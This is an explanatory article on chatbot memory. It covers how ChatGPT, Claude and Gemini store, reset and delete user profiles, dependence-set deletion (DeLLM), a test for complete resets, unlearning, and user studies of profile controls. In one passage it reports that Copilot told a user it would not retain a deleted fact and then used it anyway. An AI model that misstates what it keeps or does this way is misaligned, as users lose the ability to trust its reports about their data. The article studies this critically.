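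Anthropic makes a stronger promise, telling users that they can see exactly what Claude remembers and that everything is in the list of topics. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow this, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. If they later switch the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved. This works as a reset for one category of information, so someone can have the assistant forget an illness but remember their job. It might not help the teacher, though, because a judgement about someone's persistence isn't in any of the categories Anthropic names.

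Gemini users had no comparable page until November 2026, when Google began to roll out its memory summary. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes categories for the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the text directly or type an instruction such as "remove this", and they can view a history of changes. Google limits the feature to adults in the United States who pay for one of its AI plans and use Gemini in English, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, though only in a browser.

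Before this, a user could ask Gemini what it remembered, but Ellis found the answers inconsistent and often incomplete. The new page also helps with information the user never typed into a chat, because Gemini draws on connected apps.

### An assistant can stop mentioning something without forgetting it

According to OpenAI, the "Don't mention this again" option in ChatGPT's memory summary reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from.

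This is enough for some purposes. In its post on dreaming, OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should follow. Someone who has just broken up with Stan may want that and not care whether the name is still in an old chat.

It is a poor remedy for a judgement that distorts advice. OpenAI doesn't explain how the option works, but suppose ChatGPT follows it by adding an instruction to the prompt. The model would then receive

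[*M* ‖ "do not mention *m*₆" ‖ *q*]

and *m*₆, the statement that the teacher gives up easily, would still be there. The model might never refer to it again and still recommend the less demanding career. The teacher would also have lost the best clue to what was happening, since an assistant that openly says "you tend to give up on things" at least gives the user something to dispute. So the option can turn visible adaptation into hidden adaptation.

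In a small test of deletion, Ellis told Gemini that she had two cats, then typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into the box on the memory page. Afterwards, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats in its memory. Such a record would matter a great deal to someone who had asked Gemini to forget a pregnancy.

### Rebuilding a profile from old chats

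The biggest weakness of ChatGPT's reset is that it leaves past chats in place, so ChatGPT can rebuild the profile from them. Suppose the teacher selects "Delete and turn off memory", misses the convenience, and turns memory back on four days later. The background process could then process the chat about the evening course again and produce the same inference.

To prevent this, the teacher has to delete the chat first and then wait, because OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect right away. It is harder for a user to start a new profile while keeping years of useful chats, since OpenAI's help page lists no setting that makes memory ignore everything before a certain date.

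Two newer features come close to solving the problem. Since October 2026, users have been able to lock a chat, which hides it from the ordinary history and stops new messages in it from personalising other chats. But locking doesn't remove anything ChatGPT has already remembered from the chat. Users can also group chats into a project with its own memory, and since August 2026 OpenAI has let them apply this setting to existing projects. Chats inside such a project and chats outside it can't use each other's memories. The teacher could open a new project for career questions and get something like a clean start there, but the old profile would still affect every other chat.

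On accounts with ChatGPT's older controls, if the user switches off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information it has derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Leaving the setting off long enough therefore deletes that information rather than just pausing its use. The chats and the separate list of saved memories remain, so ChatGPT has the same material to work from if the user turns the setting back on.

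Claude's reset is better in this respect. It also covers the memories in projects, and Anthropic says that Claude starts from scratch if the user turns memory on again. Claude now saves memories during the chat, so no daily process rereads the history and restores what the user deleted.

But the newer system has also made deleting a chat less effective. In Anthropic's older version, which still exists for some business customers, deleting a chat also removed its information from Claude's summary. In the newer version, the memories stay until the user deletes them separately. This lets users clear out old chats without losing what Claude has learned, but anyone who assumes that deleting an embarrassing chat also deletes the memories from it will be wrong.

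Resetting Claude's memory also leaves the old chats searchable, and the search is on by default for subscribers. Claude links to any old chat it uses, so users can at least see when it has used one. Someone who wants a complete fresh start would need to switch the search off or delete the chats.

Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want to stop Gemini from using it for personalisation. If the information is also in a connected app, Google tells them to disconnect the app as well, because Gemini might still find the information in the app if they only delete the chats, or in an old chat if they only disconnect the app. Deleting the original email or photo may take days to affect Gemini.

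By default, Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months, so users don't have to clear old material themselves. They can shorten this period to 3 months, extend it to 36, or turn automatic deletion off. But switching Keep Activity off and on again restores Gemini's access to the apps that were connected before. A user who turned it off to avoid personalisation based on their email also needs to disconnect the email account.

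Profiles can now also move between companies. Google's *Make the switch* announced that users could import memories and their whole chat history from other assistants. Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing and exporting memories. These features make a reset less risky, because a user can save a copy of the profile, delete the original, and restore the useful parts later. But changing provider doesn't guarantee a fresh start. If the teacher uploads the old chats to Gemini, the information about the evening course will be transferred too.

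### Chats that leave the profile out

ChatGPT users who only want one answer without the profile can use a temporary chat and don't need to delete anything. When OpenAI introduced temporary chats alongside memory in February 2024, it said that they "won't use memory". In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) also reported that temporary chats neither used nor updated memory.

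The personalised version of ChatGPT's temporary chat arrived on August 27, 2026. OpenAI described the unpersonalised version as the default, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* confirmed this with a check two days later. OpenAI's current help page, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, no longer states which version is the default, only that users can turn personalisation off before they begin. They can't change the setting after the first message, so someone who learned in 2024 that "temporary" meant "without memory" now has to check a menu before starting a chat.

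OpenAI had reason to make the change, because some people want a chat that draws on what ChatGPT knows about them but adds nothing to it, for example when planning a surprise party for a spouse who shares the account. The problem is that the same name now covers chats that use the profile and chats that don't, and the first kind is useless for checking how the profile affects an answer.

The four kinds of chat in the next table differ in what the model receives and in what happens to the conversation later.

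| Kind of chat | Uses the profile | Follows standing instructions | Can affect later chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalised | No | No | Only if the user saves it |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalised | Yes | Yes | Only if the user saves it |
| Claude incognito chat | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | No | No | Yes |

Users can save ChatGPT's temporary chats, so a conversation that began without the user's profile can end up contributing to it. Claude doesn't allow this because, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, users can't save an incognito chat to their history or reopen it after closing it.

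In an incognito chat, Claude still has access to the user's personal preferences and writing styles, so in the notation used earlier, the model receives [*I* ‖ *q*] rather than [*q*]. This is usually harmless, since users write their preferences themselves. But a user who told Claude to be encouraging and has forgotten won't get a neutral second opinion from an incognito chat.

Claude also has a switch that turns memory off for a single chat while keeping the chat in the history. Claude doesn't add that chat to memory, but it can still find it later by searching past chats. A ChatGPT user asked OpenAI for the same kind of switch in a forum post, *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, complaining of having to choose between a saved chat and one without memory.

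Gemini has the most convenient way to compare answers. Google describes an option, "Try without personalization", that regenerates a personalised answer without the profile. This option is close to the button that the toolbar experiments suggested, and it makes it much easier to collect the several pairs of answers needed for a fair comparison.

Users can also turn Personal Intelligence off in the middle of a Gemini chat, but Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat, including any personalised answers, so a new chat is a cleaner test. Temporary chats are another option. When Google introduced them in 2025, Android Authority reported that they excluded personalised responses and connected apps.

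### Later messages can preserve what the user deleted

Deleting the chat in which a fact first appeared often leaves the fact recoverable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that later messages in which the assistant used the fact can still reveal it.

In one demonstration, Ohrimenko used Gemini's option to delete individual exchanges. The user told Gemini "I live in Paris" and then asked if there was a river nearby, if swimming there was possible, and which museums to visit. The user then deleted every exchange that mentioned Paris by name. Two answers remained, one about the ban on swimming in the Seine and one that recommended the Louvre and other museums. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that named a preferred city, Gemini wrote that the applicant's preferred location was Paris.

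ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot failed simpler tests. A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. With Copilot, the user also removed the fact from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then used it because the text was still in the chat. Ohrimenko ran these demonstrations in August 2026 and reported them to the companies, which acknowledged her reports. They are single examples, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

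Ohrimenko proposes a stricter definition of deletion. If a user deletes message *m*, the system must also delete every message whose context included *m*, every message whose context included one of those, and so on. She calls the resulting set the dependence set:

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′), for every *m*′ whose context included *m*

A correct deletion of message *m* removes its dependence set, Dep(*m*), from the whole history *H* and leaves everything else. In her example of an eight-message conversation, message 1 is "I live in Paris". The model received message 1 when it wrote replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it wrote reply 6. The dependence set is therefore {1, 2, 4, 8}, and the system can keep messages 3, 5, 6 and 7.

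The teacher's profile has the same kind of dependencies. The late-night chat led to *m*₆, which then shaped an answer about changing jobs. If the background process later reads that answer, it may add to the profile that the teacher is cautious about new careers. Deleting *m*₆ then leaves both the answer and the new statement in place, and they might not mention the evening course at all.

This definition is hard for ordinary chatbots to meet. They resend the whole conversation with each new message, so every reply depends on everything before it, and deleting the first message means deleting all the later replies. Restricting the model to the most recent messages doesn't help. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model received only the last five messages, but its final reply still contained the user's location because an earlier reply had carried it forward. Summaries create the same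 difficulty on a larger scale, since a synthesised profile depends on every chat that went into it.

Her solution, DeLLM, is a program that sits between the user and the model. For each question, it retrieves up to five past messages with similar meanings and sends the model only those. It records which messages went into each reply as arrows in a graph. When the user asks to delete something, the program finds the matching messages, follows the arrows, and removes everything they lead to. It doesn't store the deletion request, so it avoids leaving the kind of trace Ellis found in Gemini.

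Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models and two sets of invented facts. One set consisted of statements by 100 fictional people, and the other of longer statements about fictional authors. She asked each system to delete certain facts and then asked questions about them, and another model judged the answers. For comparison, she tested a model without memory and an ordinary system that kept the conversation and was told to remove things on request. The table gives the share of correct answers about the deleted facts.

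| Facts and model | Without memory | Ordinary memory, after the request | DeLLM, after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people, GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 96% | 2.5% |
| Fictional people, GPT-5 nano | 1.7% | 98.5% | 2.5% |
| Fictional authors, GPT-4.1 nano | 32.5% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Fictional authors, GPT-5 nano | 35% | 95% | 37.5% |

Asking the ordinary system to forget had almost no effect, and in one case it improved recall. GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the fictional authors rose from 89% before the request to 95% after it. Ohrimenko suggests the likely reason is that the request repeated the fact and put it closer to the question, as a user does by typing "forget that I live in Paris".

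After the deletions, DeLLM's accuracy on questions about the deleted facts fell to about the level of a model without memory, while its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep was at least as high as before. Sending so few messages reduced accuracy in a separate test of recall from long conversations, from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with the other. DeLLM was more accurate than the ordinary system on questions about the fictional authors.

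Records of what came from what are clearly worth having, because the simpler method of deleting every message that resembles the request deletes either too much or too little. Ohrimenko tried this method on 20 of the fictional people, with different thresholds for how similar a message had to be. To match DeLLM's success at forgetting, it had to delete so much that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to 25.8%. With a slightly stricter threshold, accuracy on the remaining facts was 86%, but the model could still answer 9% of the questions about the deleted facts.

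The experiments were easier than real use in several ways. The requests identified exactly which statement to remove, while real users may describe it vaguely. DeLLM tracks how replies depend on earlier messages, but not how the user's own messages relate to each other. If the user deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written "I usually run next to the river Seine", the second message may remain. The test questions were also directly about facts, so the results don't show whether a deleted judgement would still affect an answer's tone or advice.

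Ohrimenko suggests the system could show users every message it is about to remove, with the reason for each, and ask them to confirm. This would help the teacher even if nothing were deleted, because the list would show how far the effects of one bad evening had spread.

### A test for a complete reset

Menus and help pages can't settle whether a reset works. A better standard is that, after a reset, an assistant's answers should be indistinguishable from those it would give to a new account. For a question *q*, let *P*_R(*y* | *q*) be the probability that the reset account receives the answer *y*, and let *P*_N(*y* | *q*) be the same probability for a new account. The gap between them is

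δ(*q*) = ½ · Σ |*P*_R(*y* | *q*) − *P*_N(*y* | *q*)|, summed over all possible answers *y*

If δ is 0 for every question, the reset is complete. Suppose a judge sees one answer from one of the two accounts, chosen by a coin toss. The best possible judge can name the right account with probability ½ + δ/2. With δ = 0.1 that is 55%, barely better than guessing.

Nobody can calculate δ for a commercial assistant, because there are too many possible answers. But a tester can look for signs that it isn't 0:

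1. Tell the assistant something that it couldn't guess, such as that you have a tortoise called Bartholomew.
2. Confirm in a fresh chat that it remembers.
3. Reset the profile and wait for the deletion to take effect.
4. Turn memory back on, and allow time for any background process to run.
5. Ask about the tortoise in fresh chats, both directly ("What is my pet called?") and indirectly ("What should I arrange before a long holiday?").
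6. Put the same questions to a new account with the same model, settings and standing instructions.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. ChatGPT's reset also turns memory off, and while memory is off, the assistant should behave as though it has no profile, whether or not the deletion worked. A test run then would only show that the off switch works. A test can't show whether ChatGPT rebuilds a profile from old chats until memory is on again.

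The indirect questions in step 5 matter because an assistant can avoid a subject and still be influenced by it. In the Paris example, the influence was revealed by a request for a job application, which did not look like a test of memory.

Step 6 provides the right target, which isn't always zero. In Ohrimenko's experiment, the judge accepted about a third of the answers that models without memory gave about the fictional authors. A system that scored 0% after a deletion would therefore look different from one that had never known the facts. An assistant that became evasive whenever someone mentioned tortoises would also look different. By this standard, Ellis's deletion in Gemini was incomplete, because a new account would have no memory of an edit about cats.

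It takes a fair number of chats to show that leaks are rare. If the chance of a leak in each chat is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. After 20 chats without a leak, rates up to about 14% are still consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 chats, the limit falls to about 3%. Companies and outside researchers could easily run such tests with automated accounts, but few users would.

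Going by the companies' own descriptions, ChatGPT should fail if the tester keeps the old chats, and may pass if the tester deletes them along with any files and app connections that mention the tortoise. Claude should pass with chat search off, but on a paid account with search on, it could find Bartholomew in the old conversation. The test needs one exception for ChatGPT, since OpenAI may use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off.

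Testing the deletion of a single item requires a different comparison. After the deletion, the assistant should answer as it would if it had the rest of the profile but had never learned that fact. Real users have no matching account to compare with, but a tester can create two accounts with identical histories, except that only one mentions a tortoise. The tester can then delete the tortoise from that account and compare the answers from both.

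### Why a profile in the weights would be harder to delete

All these methods work on text the company stores outside the model. If an assistant learned about its users by changing its weights, the company would have no sentence to find and remove. Each training example slightly changes a large number of weights, and later changes start from the weights that earlier ones produced. In Ohrimenko's terms, everything the model learned after the teacher's late-night chat would belong to that chat's dependence set.

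The research field that deals with this problem is called machine unlearning. Its exact methods retrain the model, or parts of it, without the unwanted data. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the full set of data and *D*_u the user's part of it, the aim is to obtain the weights

θ′ = *A*(*D* without *D*_u)

Retraining a large model without the user's data reliably removes that data's influence, but doing so whenever someone pressed a reset button would be far too expensive. Approximate methods estimate how the data influenced the weights and adjust them to try to undo that influence. They cost less, but Ohrimenko cites research in which researchers could still extract supposedly removed information from the adjusted model.

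A company could avoid the worst of this by leaving the shared model unchanged and storing what it learned about each user in a separate, small set of weights. It could then do a full reset simply by deleting that user's file. Removing only the judgement about giving up would still be difficult, because no single number in the file would represent it. The user couldn't read the file either, so the full reset would be their only dependable control.

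## Prototypes that show users their profile and let them change it

Researchers were building profiles that users could read and correct long before chatbots had memory. In *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1994), Judy Kay of the University of Sydney described two early examples, a film adviser and a set of coaches that helped people learn more about their text editor. The toolkit behind both let users view what the program had recorded about them and make sure it was right. Kay's experiments linked the profile to learning more about the editor, but this doesn't prove that viewing the profile caused the learning.

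Kay later called such profiles scrutable, meaning that users can see what a system holds about them and why, and can correct it. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of a personalised newspaper that treats its reader, Jane, as a fan of Flipper films. Jane should be able to find out that the newspaper inferred this from her high ratings of children's films about animals, and perhaps from her orders from an online film service. She can then judge whether the inference is fair.

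### Storing the evidence as well as the conclusion

Jane can get an answer only if the system has kept its evidence. Personis, a software framework for scrutable profiles, does this in four steps:

1. An application that learns something about the user sends it to the profile as a piece of evidence.
2. The profile stores the evidence with the time, the name of the application, and its type, such as an explicit statement.
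3. When an application asks for a fact about the user, a filter *F* selects the evidence that this application may see.
4. A function called a resolver, *R*, works out an answer from the selected evidence.

If *E* is all the evidence on one point, the answer is

value = *R*(*F*(*E*))

The framework recomputes this value each time an application requests it, so contradictory evidence can stay in the profile. Users can also ask what value the framework would have computed on a past date.

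This structure would suit the teacher from the earlier example. Under "persistence", the profile might hold one inference from a late-night chat in March. When the teacher asks why the assistant thinks they give up easily, it can cite that chat. The teacher can then add a statement, such as that they finished a difficult course in June, and a resolver that ranks explicit statements above inferences will change its answer. The filter could also ignore everything before a certain date, which would give the teacher a new profile without deleting years of chats.

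However, a filter hides evidence without erasing it. Mistakes are therefore easy to undo, but someone who wants the March chat gone must delete the evidence itself.

A large profile is also hard to read. Kay (2001), in *Learner Control*, says that users need an overview, a way to examine details, and explanations of unfamiliar terms. For example, a pupil who finds "minuend" (the number from which another is subtracted) in a profile of their mathematics can't correct the entry without knowing the word. Kay also suggests what-if experiments, in which users change the profile to see how the system would treat a different person, then undo the change. The teacher could remove the judgement about giving up, keep the entries about the mortgage and the daughter, and see how the career advice changes.

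### Few people looked

Kay and Marek Czarkowski built these ideas into Tutor, a series of web-based teaching systems. Students answered questions about their goals and interests, and the system added or removed passages in each lesson to suit them. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for a field trial of the first version. Of these, 29% explored the adaptive features, and 27% of that group checked what the system had included or left out, which is about nine people, or 8% of those who registered.

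The first version showed where it had removed text but not the text itself, so students had less reason to look. Users testing the second version could not inspect the adaptation effectively, and the researchers redesigned the explanations. In the third version, Tutor3, each adapted page had a link at the bottom labeled "How was this page adapted to you?" The link led to the profile answers that had affected the page, and then to a copy of the page with added text in green and omitted text in red.

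Five people tried Tutor3 while thinking aloud, all playing the same fictional student. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, a fourth found it alone, and a browser fault opened the explanation for the fifth. Once they reached the coloured page, they could generally understand it, but one never worked out how to get back to the profile and change it.

Another participant ignored the explanation at first and instead changed a profile answer, went back to the lesson and looked for differences, much as one might compare a chatbot's answers with and without memory. The participant could see the text that Tutor3 had added but not the text it had left out. A user who compares two pieces of career advice may have the same trouble, since an option the assistant never mentions is harder to notice than an odd remark.

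*Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2006) concludes that users expect systems to adapt but don't expect control over the adaptation. Five people are too few to establish that, but the field trial suggests the same. A page that displays the profile is useful to those who open it, but a company shouldn't count on many people opening it.

### How much control do people want?

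Some people don't want to control how a system adapts to them, even when they know they can. *Pros and Cons of Controllability* (Jameson and Schwarzkopf, 2002) tested this with a conference website that recommended talks. Eighteen people, nearly all students, built lists of events for imaginary colleagues and spent seven minutes with each of three versions. One updated its recommendations automatically after almost every action, one updated them only when the user pressed a button, and one made no recommendations.

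Users found about the same number of relevant events with all three. They had no clear overall preference between automatic and controlled updating, although some individuals felt strongly. One said he hated having information appear automatically. Another found pressing the button each time too time-consuming, and a third forgot the button existed and used no recommendations at all. With automatic updating, recommendations often disappeared before people had dealt with them.

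The experiment was about when to refresh a list, which matters much less than what an assistant may remember about someone's character. Seven minutes is also too short to learn what people would want after a year. But the experiment is decent evidence against making everybody approve every change, because users who forget an update button will probably forget a memory-approval button too.

Better design can reduce the conflict. Jameson reports that in a follow-up with 28 students, an improved interface removed some drawbacks of automatic updating. Preferences generally shifted towards automatic updating, though people still differed a lot. Students who saw explanations of the recommendations did slightly better on a test of how the system worked. In a separate study, five people received explanations for a shopping guide's directions. They liked the idea, but most said they had too little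 time to read the explanations and preferred to follow the guide blindly.

*Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour in an Office Environment Control System* (Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, 2005) describes software that learned when a person used devices such as a fan. It expressed what it had learned as if-then rules, such as "if the room is hot, switch the fan on", and gave each rule a level of confidence. The person could inspect the rules and override them.

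*Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2008) reports that the early version could either act without asking or interrupt the user's work to ask permission. People chose differently for different actions but often remained dissatisfied. Acceptance improved significantly after the designers moved the messages to a small separate screen, where the system could suggest pressing a button or announce that it would act in a few seconds unless the user cancelled.

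An assistant could treat memory in the same way. It might show a line beside the chat saying that it will save "tends to give up on things" unless the teacher objects. The teacher could read this at a glance while they still remember the conversation. If such lines appeared after every message, people would stop reading them.

### Guesses that no memory page displays

A language model can also form a picture of its user within one chat, even when its memory is empty. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to show users that picture and let them change it.

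They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a fairly small chatbot model whose weights Meta had released. While such a model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had language models write conversations for invented users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover these attributes from the activations. For activations *h*, a probe estimates

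*P*(attribute | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probes did far better than chance on conversations outside the training set, so the model was representing these attributes in a form that a simple classifier could read.

The dashboard showed the estimates next to the chat and updated them as the conversation continued. If a user changed one, the software shifted the activations in the corresponding direction:

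*h*′ = *h* + *N* · *w*

Here *N* sets the strength of the push, and *w* comes from a probe trained for this purpose. The model then continued as if the conversation had contained signs of, for example, a wealthier or older user.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard on everyday tasks such as planning a trip. They generally appreciated seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them expose biased behaviour. The sessions were too short to show whether people would keep looking at it once the novelty had gone.

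A probe can detect information in a model's activations that has no effect on the answer, so a display of "low status" doesn't prove that the user got worse advice because of it. If the answer changes when the user changes the estimate, that is better evidence that the estimate affects the answer, although the control may also alter something else in the activations.

Resetting stored memory can't prevent this kind of adaptation. Even when the profile *M* is empty, the model still receives the user's words, which may suggest an age or level of education. An assistant could pass the earlier test for a complete reset and still adapt this way, because it would treat a brand-new account the same. Starting a new chat removes the old chat's cues, but the first message brings new ones. Offering this dashboard requires access to the model's activations, so users of a closed product can't add it themselves.

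### Memories that users can handle

Recent designs for stored memories borrow a good deal from Kay. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Promptile* that most memory systems show users retrieved chats, summaries or facts but give them few separate pieces to edit. Their system searches a user's old chats for instructions that worked well, such as "use simple language" or a preferred sequence of steps, and stores them as fragments, along with the kind of task each belongs to. When the user starts a similar task, the system shows relevant fragments in a panel, where the user can add, remove or rearrange them before the text goes to the model.

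Promptile lets users see and edit the selected memories before the model receives them with the query. This is better than listing sources under a finished answer, because users can remove a bad memory before it affects the answer. Wan and colleagues based the design on 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and evaluated it on recorded chats. The recovered instructions improved the match between answers and what users wanted. But recorded chats can't show whether people would check the panel. Removing an instruction like "use simple language" is also much easier than recognising a slanted judgement about oneself.

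An expiry rule needs no attention from the user. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, sort facts into ten categories, plus one for everything else, and let each lose weight at its own rate. The time-based part of a memory's weight after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*H*)

where *H* is the half-life, the time in which the weight halves. It is 4 days for practical arrangements, 6 for preferences and 19 for facts about identity. After 30 days, an arrangement has less than 1% of its original weight, a preference about 3%, and a fact about identity about 33%. Other rules handle replacement. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" doesn't.

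Mullick and Tüzün tested this on 516 questions about 40 invented people, each of which required telling current facts from old ones. Their system passed 76.9% of the questions, compared with 70.5% for MemoryOS, the best competitor, and 61% for Mem0. In a stricter test of complete answers, their system was right 31.2% of the time and made up answers 13.0% of the time, compared with 18.6% and 32.2% for Mem0. So expiry and replacement rules help, but most of the system's complete answers were still not correct.

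They also wrote the test themselves, though the system still beat Mem0 on an independent one. When they removed the categories and kept only general rules, it got about as many answers right but made things up twice as often.

Expiry works better for details like a past flight than for false judgements about the user. The system would probably class the statement that the teacher gives up easily as a fact about identity, the category that fades most slowly. Memories also last longer when the system uses them often, so a judgement that keeps coming up in career advice might hardly fade. A fairer rule would make unconfirmed inferences about character expire sooner than facts the user has stated.

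### Two weeks with a companion that forgot corrections

The best recent evidence on correction in daily life comes from PAIR, an emotional-support companion. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day study of PAIR, which 19 of the 24 people recruited completed. They held 1,093 sessions, about four a day each. PAIR used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for the conversations. After each evening session, a smaller model summarised the day in up to 150 words, including any corrections, and the software added this summary to later prompts.

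Memory helped some participants. One had talked about going straight home after work and feeling inactive, then began visiting a café instead. The companion later remembered the change and praised it. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, although growing familiarity may explain part of the increase.

Corrections were less successful. Six people said that PAIR had used their feedback, while nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped making them. One corrected the companion for treating an event from three days earlier as current, but it kept doing so. Another said it relied too heavily on the first interview and treated occasional activities as habits. These are recollections from interviews, and the researchers did not trace each correction through the companion's memory.

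Short summaries probably explain some of the losses. A correction has to share a 150-word summary with the day's other events, and the profile from the first interview remains in the prompt beside it, so the model receives both versions. An assistant that stored the correction with the original statement, as Personis can, would at least have a rule for choosing between them.

Nine of the 19 participants also adapted their wording or approach to the companion. Kay had mentioned an older worry about this, known as "hunting", in which the user tries to work out the system while the system is changing to suit the user. One participant, for example, softened her language because the companion exaggerated her feelings, and it might then infer from the softer messages that she had become calmer. If she could correct the companion effectively, she wouldn't need to adjust her wording for it.

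Quan and colleagues propose a memory page that separates the user's own statements from the system's interpretations and links each entry to its source and date. Answers would link to the memories behind them, and correcting an entry would also update any summary that used it. Users could set how long the system keeps an entry and where it may use it, so that a complaint about work stays in conversations about work. These are sensible responses to the complaints, but the researchers have not tested them. Tutor's field trial gives reason to doubt that many people would visit the page, so links inside the answers may matter more.

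### Choosing how much to undo

Most mistakes don't call for a full reset. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a set of 18 recommendations from Microsoft, ask designers to make it easy to dismiss unwanted help and to correct errors. They also recommend global controls over what a system monitors and how it behaves. The guidelines cover AI products in general, but for memory they suggest a range of remedies, roughly in this order of cost to the user:

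| Remedy | What it costs the user | Failure it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the profile once | A click or a new chat | A doubtful or irrelevant use of memory in one answer | The whole profile |
| Correct an item | Finding the statement and checking that the change lasts | A false or outdated statement | Other notes based on it, unless the system updates them |
| Limit by topic | Deciding where a memory belongs | A true statement that affects unrelated answers | The statement, within its topic |
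| Restore an earlier version | Choosing a date and repeating later news | A recent change that spoiled a good profile | Errors from before that date |
| Reset everything | Explaining everything again | Errors the user can't locate, or lost trust in the profile | Old chats, unless the user deletes them |

Current products already offer some of these remedies, such as Gemini's option to regenerate an answer without personalisation and ChatGPT's separate memory for projects. Restoring an earlier version is the least developed remedy. Gemini lets users view a history of changes to its summary, which is not the same as letting them restore last month's profile. A restore option would be particularly useful for synthesised memory, where one bad rewrite can affect many sentences.

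Another guideline, to update and adapt cautiously, would make such repairs less common. A cautious system could hold back an inference drawn from one bad evening until other conversations supported it.

Suppose remedy *i* takes *c*ᵢ minutes and works with probability *p*ᵢ, and the user stops as soon as something works. If one remedy's failure doesn't affect the other's chances, the user saves time on average by first trying the one with the lower *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, even if that remedy takes longer to try.

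In an invented example, correcting an item takes one minute, explaining everything again after a reset takes 20, and checking the result takes five minutes either way. Dividing total time by the chance of success gives 25/0.95, or about 26, for a reset that works 95% of the time, and 6/*p* for a correction that works with probability *p*. The correction has the lower ratio, and so should be tried first, if *p* is above about 23%. So a correction that is likely to last is well worth trying before a reset, but someone like PAIR's disappointed users, whose corrections kept vanishing, might reasonably go straight to the reset.

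None of the four remedies that change the profile helps if the problem is the company's instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suspected that this instruction makes models more sycophantic.

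## Surveys, interviews and field studies of how people use the controls

Many users can't choose between correcting and resetting their profile because they don't know it exists or can't find the controls.

### What people believe a new chat does

Users often mistakenly believe that a new chat still starts from nothing. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about assistants' memory, with ChatGPT as the main example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a method in which software looks up stored text and adds it to the prompt.) The participants were 19 to 27 years old, and most were students. Two researchers sorted their answers into themes.

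A substantial group thought that memory lasted only for one conversation. They opened a new chat to reset an assistant that had got stuck on a bad instruction, which used to work. Others thought that memory meant adding their chats to the model's training data, which would make a reset seem pointless because a conversation can't easily be removed from the weights. A third group, often with some technical background, more accurately described a program that picks out points and stores them separately. Many said they didn't know how memory worked. One of the 18 was an AI researcher who had never used the feature, and another had switched it on but never opened the page for managing it.

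*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chat logs in which users made the opposite mistake, expecting the model to remember sessions it had no access to. One user began by saying that their laptop had just died during an earlier conversation about physics. In many of these cases the user soon found out because the assistant asked for the missing details, but someone who wrongly believes that a new chat is blank gets no such signal.

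People are much more likely to know that personalisation exists than to know what happens to their chats. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 17 of 20 participants were already familiar with personalisation in ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 asked whether they knew six facts, including that the settings for deleting chats or stopping storage vary between companies. Of those who answered, 43% knew none of the six. DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative to the big chatbots, so it has an interest in such results. It did not report how many people had reviewed, paused or cleared a memory.

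### What people ask for

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted to view, edit and delete individual memories, and one wanted a timer that would delete them automatically. Several objected to the system changing memories without telling them. One wanted to know which memory a new one had replaced, and another suggested a warning icon that would show the change and ask whether to accept it. A third participant wanted to see the system's level of confidence in each inference. One person wanted the system to have no memory at all, so that each task would be independent.

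Products now offer some of this, such as Claude's editable topics and Gemini's history of changes. Asking users to approve every update is a more doubtful idea, though Zhang and colleagues recommend a version of it. After a few minutes, one participant in Jameson and Schwarzkopf's experiment forgot that the update button existed. Interviews also can't show whether someone who asks for a warning icon would still read it in the third month.

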